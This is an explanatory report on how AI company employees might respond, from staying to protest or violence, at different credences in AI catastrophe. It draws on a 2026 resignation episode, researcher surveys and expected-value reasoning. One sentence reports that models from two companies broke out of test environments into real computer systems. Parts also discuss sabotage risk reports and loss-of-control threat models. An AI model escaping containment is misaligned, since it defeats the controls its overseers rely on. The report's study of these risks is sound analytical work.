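# What an AI company employee should do at different levels of confidence that AI could kill many people

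## The question and the range of possible responses

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it may kill very many people, or everyone. What they should do, and how that should change as they become more confident, is a question in applied ethics and decision theory. Philosophers have long worked on parts of it, including the ethics of risk and the ethics of breaking the law. Mostly specialists discussed the AI version until September 2026, when three researchers at one company, one of whom was leaving, discussed it publicly.

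On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our ..." Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reproduces the post and a follow-up, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani,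 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. He estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* and Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* both print the sign as greater-than, so any report that puts his estimate under 10% is wrong. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also called the risk from existing models "low" and did not say how people would die, as GDN Online reported.

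Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, then wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He was posting in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

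So Coxon and Hubinger agreed in public about the danger. Coxon left the industry altogether and Hubinger stayed in his job.

### Credence, catastrophe and extinction

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. For example, Hubinger's credence that AI will kill everyone within ten years is above 0.1. This describes what Hubinger believes, and how much evidence it provides about the actual risk is a separate question.

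In the rest of this report, *catastrophe* means an event caused by AI that kills very many people, and *extinction* means one that kills everyone. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so a consistent person must consider catastrophe at least as likely as extinction, and may consider it much more likely. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks the probability of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or biological ones, is well worth debating. He also complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things.

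The September exchange shows some of this looseness. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, while Marks's bracket includes outcomes that fall short of that. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years off, and Hubinger's was ten years. Three colleagues can agree with one another's posts while thinking of different events or dates, so a credence is usable only if it specifies both.

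Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two ways AI could kill many people: people use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to create biological or chemical agents, or people lose control of the AI itself. The second worry is based largely on the possibility of self-improvement, in which AI systems that do AI research could get better faster than anyone can check them. This worry grew in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

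Many informed people are not persuaded. Newport, a computer scientist, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he thinks that agents that run unsupervised for long periods with hacking tools are dangerous, and that the companies could stop working on them with almost no loss of projected revenue.

### Ten responses

An employee can stay to reduce the risk, as Hubinger does. They can work on making the technology safer, or bring caution to decisions that might otherwise lack it.

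Objecting internally means arguing against a plan in meetings and memos, or taking the matter to the board. Employees can also object collectively, which tends to make their objections public. In July 2026, by Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Objecting is not always safe. CNN (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed one of its products. OpenAI says the firing was unrelated to her opposition, and she denies the reason it gave.

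An employee can also refuse certain work and carry on with the rest. Coxon's appeal to other researchers comes close to proposing this. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he asked whether they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind" (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward). Someone who answered no could decline to work on that run and keep doing other work at the company.

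An employee can quit without saying anything in public, which is sometimes what the employer would like, or quit and speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company made keeping his vested equity conditional on a promise not to disparage it. He refused to sign and eventually kept the equity. Coxon quit and warned the public. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Fortune's (2026) account of why Coxon's post went viral lists people who had done the same before him, including Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and Jan Leike in 2024, both far better known in the field than Coxon was.

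A further step is to disclose confidential information, by giving a regulator, legislator or journalist documents or facts that the company keeps secret. Coxon did not do this; Fortune observed that he revealed nothing that was not already public. Antonin compares him with the Facebook employee whose company's internal research on teenage girls and Instagram reached the newspapers in 2021, but that case involved internal documents, while Coxon offered only his own testimony. Secrecy agreements can make even testimony awkward. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, covered in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, complaining that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risk.

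People inside and outside the companies can protest lawfully. In 2026 Michael Trazzi led marches on the headquarters of the major AI developers to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if all the others did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls the marches slightly surreal, because some of the executives had already informally said something similar.

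The next responses on the list are unlawful. Civil disobedience is open, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy, and on most accounts it is nonviolent. For example, a protester might sit in a company's doorway and wait for the police. Property damage means destroying equipment or buildings, and violence means injuring or killing people. The burdensome measure Coxon had in mind was a policy, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’*. He did not ask for any of these unlawful responses. They belong on the list because a high enough credence might seem to call for them, and anyone who thinks it doesn't call for them needs a reason.

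| Response | Cost to the person | Harm to others | Legality | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and reduce the risk | Low; pay and equity continue | Disputed, since the work may also speed up dangerous systems | Legal | High; the person can leave later |
| Object internally | Usually modest, sometimes the job | Very little | Legal | High |
| Refuse certain work | Reassignment or dismissal | Little; colleagues may have to take over | Usually legal, though it may breach a contract | Fairly high |
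| Quit quietly | Pay, unvested equity, inside knowledge | Little | Legal | Partial; the employer may not want the person back |
| Quit and warn | As above, plus public scrutiny | Damage to the employer's name; needless alarm if the warning is wrong | Generally legal, within contract terms | Low; nobody can unsay it |
| Disclose confidential information | Lawsuits, possibly prosecution | Depends on the content; technical secrets could help a rival or an attacker | Varies with the material, the recipient and the country | None once the information is out |
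| Join lawful protest | Low for outsiders; an employee may risk the job | Inconvenience | Legal | High |
| Commit civil disobedience | Arrest, a fine, a criminal record | Disruption, usually short | Illegal | Partial; the blockade ends and the record stays |
| Damage property | Probably prison | Financial loss, and danger to anyone nearby | Illegal | Low |
| Use violence | Long imprisonment or death | Injury and death | Illegal | None |

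The order of the list is only approximate. Joining a march is a smaller sacrifice than quitting and much easier to undo, but it comes later because it openly opposes the employer. A disclosure that leads to a lawsuit can harm the employee far more than a night in a police cell. An employee can also combine responses, such as refusing one project while arguing against another, or quitting and then joining a march.

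The possible responses range from staying in the job to violence, and they differ most sharply in how much they harm other people. An employee who quits mainly gives up their own money and prospects. Someone who destroys a building or attacks a person harms people who have not agreed to it. Staying is the most comfortable response, but it may be far from the least harmful. If work at an AI company brings catastrophe closer, staying exposes everyone to risk.

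### The simple view

On 5 October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asking in effect what a person should do if their employer might destroy the world. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, says one of them, apparently Coxon, described his thinking in steps: he did not want to take part, he would resign, and he would more or less tell people. He had no idea what the fourth step was.

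One way to fill in the fourth step is the simple view, on which the higher a person's credence in catastrophe, the more drastic their response should be. For illustration, someone at 1% might stay and work on safety, someone at 10% might quit and warn others, and someone at 60% might start breaking the law. The view orders the responses from mildest to most drastic and gives each a probability threshold, so that *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃ and so on. A person with credence *p* takes the most drastic response whose threshold *p* exceeds. In a weaker version of the view, passing a threshold makes the response permissible, and in a stronger version it makes the response a duty.

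Much of the public reaction rests on reasoning like this. Merchant (2026), in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, asks why companies that see even a small chance of AI wiping out humanity are still building it. Some commenters also reasoned in reverse, concluding that because Hubinger had not quit, he did not really believe his own figure.

The simple view assumes, among other things, that the credence is reliable enough to guide decisions. For that, it must be about a definite event by a given date and be based at least partly on evidence.

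The simple view also makes an assumption about what a single person can change. Because it bases how much someone should do only on how likely a catastrophe is, it assumes that a drastic act has a larger *marginal effect* than a mild one, meaning that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more, and that this advantage does not shrink as the danger grows. Many people at the AI companies seem to doubt that quitting has this larger effect. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, everyone involved appears to think the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop it alone, because whoever stops hands the lead to whoever worries least. A person who accepts that could think a catastrophe 50% likely and still see nothing to gain by resigning.

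The view also assumes that a high enough probability of catastrophe can outweigh any harm the response does to other people. Many moral theories include *moral constraints*, rules against doing certain things to people even when breaking the rule would produce a better outcome. If such constraints exist, some entries in the table might have no threshold, or one higher than any credence a real person could justify.

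Finally, thousands of people work at these companies, and their estimates of the risk differ widely, even though many of them have access to much the same evidence. If each person acts only on their own estimate, as the simple view implies they should, whoever has the highest estimate will take the most drastic action.

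## What a stated probability of catastrophe means

A figure like 10% leaves out most of what the person giving it believes. This makes AI researchers' numbers hard to use in the simple view, which relies on one number from each person.

### Which event, by when, and if people do what?

Some of the best-known estimates look similar but measure different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% alongside 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. Hinton's is also for extinction, but Axios gives no date for it. Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which includes many outcomes that leave most people alive.

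Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, has given different probabilities for different bad outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46%, between Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95% and Yann LeCun at under 0.01%. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, 46% was his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only 20% to most people dying in that period, which is the better figure for his credence in catastrophe. His recent warnings are more informative, though they contain no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios quotes him as expecting that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will lose control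 of it permanently, and then most people "could die".

Some insiders won't give a figure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he doesn't know his probability of literal extinction but thinks humanity will need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Other insiders, at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, criticized the extinction warnings as vague, according to a BBC report cited in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026).

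Two people can give the same probability for the same event by the same date but base it on very different beliefs. Suppose Ada thinks superintelligence has a 12.5% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does. Ben thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving in that time and a 12.5% chance of killing everyone if it does. Multiplying gives each of them a 10% chance of extinction. If a company then announces that it has built superintelligence, Ada's estimate rises to 80% and Ben's to 12.5%. They should also feel differently about a ban. It would remove the same ten percentage points of risk by either estimate, but Ada would give up only a 2.5% chance of getting superintelligence and surviving it, while Ben would give up a 70% chance.

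Cleo also says 10%. She thinks the risk would be 50% if governments did nothing and 5% if they imposed strict controls, and she is about 89% sure they will impose them. Her estimate is low because she expects people to act on the warnings, so it would be too low if officials took it as a reason not to act.

A reader commenting on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) illustrated this problem with an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, and people were certain to divert it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but people would still need to divert it. Forecasters can avoid this problem for asteroids by estimating the risk if nobody responds. They can't easily do the same for AI, because people build it, and companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that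 sells.

### Surveys and tournaments

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains the method in the group's *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. The team offered them $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not especially attract people who were worried about AI. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Each got one of three versions of a question, chosen at random. The broadest version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked only about cases where human inability to control AI caused that outcome.

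The median answer was 5% for both the broad version and the hundred-year version, but 10% for the version about loss of control. The loss-of-control figure should be no higher than the broad one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result shows how much wording can change a median. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is for extinction alone.

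Respondents' estimates varied widely, which the median doesn't show. For the broad version, the mean was 16.2%, over three times the median. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

The newest results in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, 2026), come from a survey answered in 2024. Most respondents were academics without company ties, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander thinks the figures would be higher today.

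Worried people may have been more willing to respond. Grace tested this on the 2023 data by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is decent evidence that worried people responding more did not produce the result. It is also somewhat disappointing as expert judgement, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% for a self-selected audience at Harvard that answered a similar question.

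The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. Grace discusses an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They put the probability of extinction almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. She notes that researchers have observed this only once.

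In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records on other topics) spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people in either group changed their minds, even though participants could earn money for being persuasive.

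Those forecasts are now four years old. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the institute's newer project, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

So an employee with a 10% credence is not an outlier in the field, but the surveys are weak evidence on whether 10% is close to correct. They also don't show what the employee should do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but someone could hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

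### Low risk now and high risk later

Hubinger called the risk from existing models low in the same week that he put the chance of extinction above 10%. These views are consistent. A 10% risk over ten years averages about 1% a year, so if this year's risk is much lower than that, the risk in later years must be higher.

Hubinger had looked closely at the near-term risk as one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report independently. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is far longer, at 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), it covers misalignment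 in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

A low risk rating for today's models may be weak evidence about later ones. Today's models might pose little risk because alignment training worked, or only because they can't yet do much harm. If they are safe only because they are weak, the rating becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

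Most of the worry is about AI systems that have not been fully built. Of the 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe risks.

Newport thinks that the September warnings blurred what these systems are. He reads Hubinger's "AI" as meaning only the unsupervised hacking agents that Newport wants the companies to stop building. Such an agent repeatedly prompts a language model, with its guardrails removed, for its next action and then carries it out with hardly any checks. Millions of programmers use tamer versions that alarm nobody. If he is right, the 10% depends on the companies building agents that they could choose not to build. Newport guesses that they build them because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence as salvation.

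Newport's point about the decision is good, and Hubinger could accept it without changing his number, since he presumably assumes that the race goes on. Newport is less convincing when he treats the dangerous category as narrow, because a company that wants AI to do its research will want agents that work for days with powerful tools and little supervision. His view that language models are too patchy to become superintelligent is also a forecast, and he made it after a year in which, as Axios notes, AI advanced greatly in autonomy, hacking and AI research.

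### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They see three ways to justify a forecast. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has a theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster has a good record.

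They then argue that a good record can't help here. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a rival is equally good except that she never goes below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Showing from their scores, with 95% confidence, who is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, both standard scoring rules. The number needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, where ε is the rival's lowest possible answer. With a floor of 10%, the same formulas still give around ten thousand and a million forecasts, respectively. So somebody could be excellent on elections and wars and far too high on extinction without anyone finding out.

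The logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to round up from zero, because they get an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that then happens.

The authors limit their objection to public policy. They think a state must be able to justify restrictions to people who reasonably reject the forecast, but they allow that forecasts may help "companies and other private decision makers". An employee who is thinking of resigning is a private decision maker, and doesn't have to prove the 10% to anyone first. The objection becomes much stronger if the employee wants to impose burdens on other people because of the number, for instance by campaigning for a ban or blockading a building.

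One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no past cases or theory to support that either. They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This assumes that building the technology needs no justification by default, which people who think the companies are risking everyone's lives will not accept.

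Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that lets development go ahead is guessing that the risk is small, even if nobody states a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let other people check later who was right about AI progress. This is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, but nobody would be alive after an extinction to check the forecasts of it.

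Their case against treating 10% as a measurement is hard to rebut, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, and they don't claim it does.

### The weight behind a credence

Two people can have the same credence based on very different amounts of evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the *weight* of the evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about half heads has a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads. So does someone with a bent coin they have never tossed. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the first person should barely change their credence. If the second person began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, they should raise theirs to 11/12, or about 0.92.

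Estimates about AI are more like the bent coin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A median that moves thirteen years in one year was based on little evidence. Axios observes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An aircraft engineer who gave a 10% chance of a crash would presumably base it on test results.

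The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three things people mean by confidence in an estimate: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate would change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor give AI forecasts less weight because of the first two. An employee should also think hard about the third. Someone who expects next year's models to move their estimate from 10% to either 1% or 50% has more reason to keep options open than someone whose estimate will probably stay at 10%.

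### Holding a range

It may seem more honest to say "2% to 40%". What that means depends on who says it. One person might think it equally likely that alignment turns out to be easy, with a 2% risk, or hard, with a 40% risk. This person has an exact credence after all:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21

The range describes what they might learn, and 21% is what they believe now. Similarly, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but prefers to show the whole range, warning that a single average misleads when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

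The philosopher James Joyce, by contrast, argues in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) that thin evidence often supports no exact number, and that a person who picks one anyway is pretending to know more than they do. He represents a person's state of mind as a set of credences, rather like a committee. Each member has a precise opinion and revises it in the normal way as evidence comes in, and the person definitely believes only what the members agree on. If the members' probabilities of catastrophe range from 2% to 40%, the person is more confident of survival than of catastrophe, because every member is. But they have no settled view on whether catastrophe is more likely than rolling a six, or on whether its probability exceeds the 10% threshold for quitting used in the earlier illustration of the simple view.

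Adam Elga's objection, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), is that people like this can turn down free money. Take some claim about AI other than extinction, so that a winner could collect, and suppose that a person's credence in it runs from 2% to 40%. Someone offers two bets, one straight after the other:

| | If the claim is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $80 | win $20 |
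| Bet B | win $85 | lose $15 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

With an exact credence *p*, bet A is worth 20 − 100*p* dollars on average, which is positive below 20%. Bet B is worth 100*p* − 15, which is positive above 15%. So anyone with an exact credence will want at least one of them. For the person with the range, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, and on most accounts of imprecise credence they may refuse both. They then miss the $5 they knew they were certain to gain by taking both. A defender can say that they should plan ahead and consider the two bets together. Elga replies that once the choice about bet A is past, it doesn't affect what bet B is worth, so it shouldn't affect whether they take bet B.

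The same thing can happen over a career. An employee turns down a transfer to the safety team because the risk may be only 2%, and a month later turns down a promotion on the main model because it may be 40%. Each refusal is defensible on its own, but together they may leave the employee worse off, by their own standards, than settling on almost any number in the range. Joyce seems right that thin evidence supports only a range, and Elga seems right that having a range doesn't justify putting off every choice.

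### Money, colleagues and reputation

All these estimates come from people whose jobs, friends and, often, shares may influence their judgment. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a commenter objected to his taking equity, arguing that someone in that role should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that equity can bias what people believe, and that even with accurate beliefs it can leave them wanting something other than what is best for the world. He decided to keep thinking about the question but accept the equity for now, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own security and family. He also noted that an employee with no shares may still fear losing their salary.

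An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their judgement, and that they worried more about the influence of their social circle, their secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of having inside knowledge. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that sways them. Another employee had legally pledged half of their shares to charity, which reduces the role of greed but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a donor also wants the share price to rise. One commenter concluded that staff should refuse equity and make an explicit plan to resist the views of the people around them, and that pessimists need such a plan too.

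Love of the work can bias a person's judgment of AI risk, even without shares in an AI company. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, describes years of "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on with work he loved. Until ChatGPT came out, he told himself that the catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them. The letter is meant to persuade safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies, so it is not neutral evidence about anyone else, but the motivated reasoning he describes is common enough.

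Other pressures push estimates up. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into the field, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and in AI safety circles giving a high number can be a sign of commitment. Someone who has resigned and warned the public would find it embarrassing to lower their estimate to 1%. Selection may also partly explain why senior employees are the most concerned, as Marks says they are. They probably know more, but some of them went into the field because they were already worried. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, as Alexander documents, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. His worry therefore didn't start with anything he saw inside those companies, and it is hard to argue that he invented the danger to sell a product.

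Sacrifice is good evidence that a person believes the probability they state, but it doesn't show that the probability is right. Kokotajlo put about $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms, and Coxon probably gave up more. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduces, "I would burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. His statement is weaker evidence because nobody is offering that trade.

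Money has not pushed every estimate down. Anthropic's staff were talking about extinction weeks before a share sale that, according to Axios, could value the company at $2 trillion. Money may do more to distort employees' belief that the world is better off with them inside the company. An employee who believes that can think catastrophe is frighteningly likely and still keep their equity.

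## Expected value and the difference one person can make

The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen gives the example of two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so in expectation it saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 people. Someone who goes by expected value gives to B, knowing that the money will probably save nobody.

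The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does a similar sum for an AI company. GPT-5 had not come out when he wrote, and he supposed for the sake of argument that releasing it had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

So the release would kill 8,000 people on average, though in fact either nobody would die or everybody would. If a million planets like ours took the same chance, we would expect one to lose its whole population, which averages out to 8,000 deaths per planet. Häggström gives this figure very serious weight, but he doesn't think it settles whether the release is wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living a religious life.

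### What one employee can change

Häggström's calculation suits a company deciding whether to release a model, because holding the model back would remove all the risk from the release. Whether it is acceptable to impose such a risk on people is a separate question. An employee who resigns removes much less of the risk, because the company will probably carry on without them.

Let *p* be the employee's credence in catastrophe and *L* the number of lives lost if it happens. Let *f* be the share of the risk that an act removes, so an act that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% has an *f* of 0.1. The act's marginal effect is *p* × *f*, which in that case is one percentage point. Finally, let *C* be the act's cost, in lives or something equally bad, including any good that the act prevents. By expected value, the act is better than doing nothing when

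*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

Nobody has measured *f* for a resignation. It would be one in a million if, for instance, the resignation had a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a government to adopt a safety measure it would otherwise have rejected, and the measure removed a thousandth of the risk. With that *f* and 8 billion lives at stake, quitting does this much good before subtracting its cost:

| Credence in catastrophe | Marginal effect of quitting | Expected lives saved |
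|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |

These numbers are large for a decision about a job. They grow in proportion to *p*, as someone who holds the simple view would hope, but also in proportion to *f*, which is much harder to estimate. Informed people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe mostly differ by a factor of about a hundred, while reasonable guesses about *f* could easily differ by a factor of ten thousand.

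Drake Thomas said he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. If he meant one percentage point, that improvement would save 80 million lives in expectation, 100,000 times as many as quitting would at a credence of 10% in the table. So someone could sincerely accept his trade and still see no point in resigning.

### Each act has its own threshold

Dividing both sides of the inequality by *f* × *L* gives the credence above which an act is worth taking:

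*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose an employee would lose $2 million by quitting, about what Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024, and would otherwise have given all of it to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites a 2019 estimate that such a charity prevents one young child's death for every $3,710 it receives. At that rate, the $2 million would save about 540 children. With *f* at one in a million, *f* × *L* is 8,000, so the threshold for quitting is 540/8,000, or 6.75%.

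A colleague who would have spent the $2 million on a house gives up much less good by quitting. If losing the house is as bad as one death, the colleague's threshold for quitting is 1/8,000, or about 0.01%. So the selfish employee should quit at a far lower credence than the generous one. This result is odd, but correct if the aim is to save as many lives as possible.

Thresholds also differ between acts, and not always in the order the simple view assumes. The figures for *f* and *C* in this table are invented, apart from the 540:

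| Act | Share of risk removed (*f*) | Cost in lives (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo against a plan | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.125% |
| Quit quietly | 1 in a million | 540 | 6.75% |
| Quit and warn the public | 3 in a million | 600 | 2.5% |
| Something as harmful as 10,000 deaths | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 125% |

Quitting and warning is more drastic than quitting quietly, but it has a lower threshold here because it does three times as much good and its downsides are only slightly greater. An employee who thinks catastrophe is 5% likely should therefore either quit and warn or stay. The last act has a threshold above 100%, so it would be a mistake even for someone certain of catastrophe. This follows from expected value alone, without assuming any moral constraint against harming people.

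Passing a threshold shows only that an act is better than doing nothing. When several acts pass, the best is the one with the highest *p* × *f* × *L* − *C*. At a credence of 10%, this value is about 8 lives for the memo, 260 for quitting quietly, and 1,800 for quitting and warning.

Staying and giving the money to AI safety might do better than all of these. The *Summary* of Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* includes a rough calculation, which she considers conservative, in which $1 billion spent on AI safety removes 1% of the risk of extinction by AI. If smaller sums work in proportion, $2 million removes 0.002% of the risk. At a credence of 10%, that saves 16,000 lives in expectation. The employee would also have to subtract any risk added by the work that earns the money, which could be more than the donation removes. If donating is still better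 than quitting after that subtraction, a higher credence won't reverse the result, because a higher *p* raises the value of both.

Häggström also describes a version of his sum that counts future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If *L* is that number, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström thinks this is an impractical detour when everyone alive now is at risk. Counting future people would also make the employee's credence almost irrelevant. If quitting meant losing 540 lives, the credence needed to justify it would fall from 6.75% to roughly one in 20 million, so someone at 1% and someone at 50% should both quit, provided that quitting helps at all.

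### When more confidence weakens the case

Quitting might not help, and it could make things worse if, for instance, a more careless person takes over the work. *f* would then be negative, and the higher an employee's credence, the stronger their reason to stay. If *f* is minus one in a million, resigning adds 80 expected deaths at a credence of 1% and 4,000 at 50%.

Different estimates of *f* could explain why two colleagues who agree about the danger act differently. Suppose both put catastrophe at 50%, but one thinks quitting has an *f* of plus one in a million and the other thinks it is minus one in a million. Their estimates of the expected lives saved by resigning differ by 8,000. If new evidence raises both estimates of the danger to 90%, the difference grows to 14,400. Coxon and Hubinger may differ in this way, though neither has published such a calculation.

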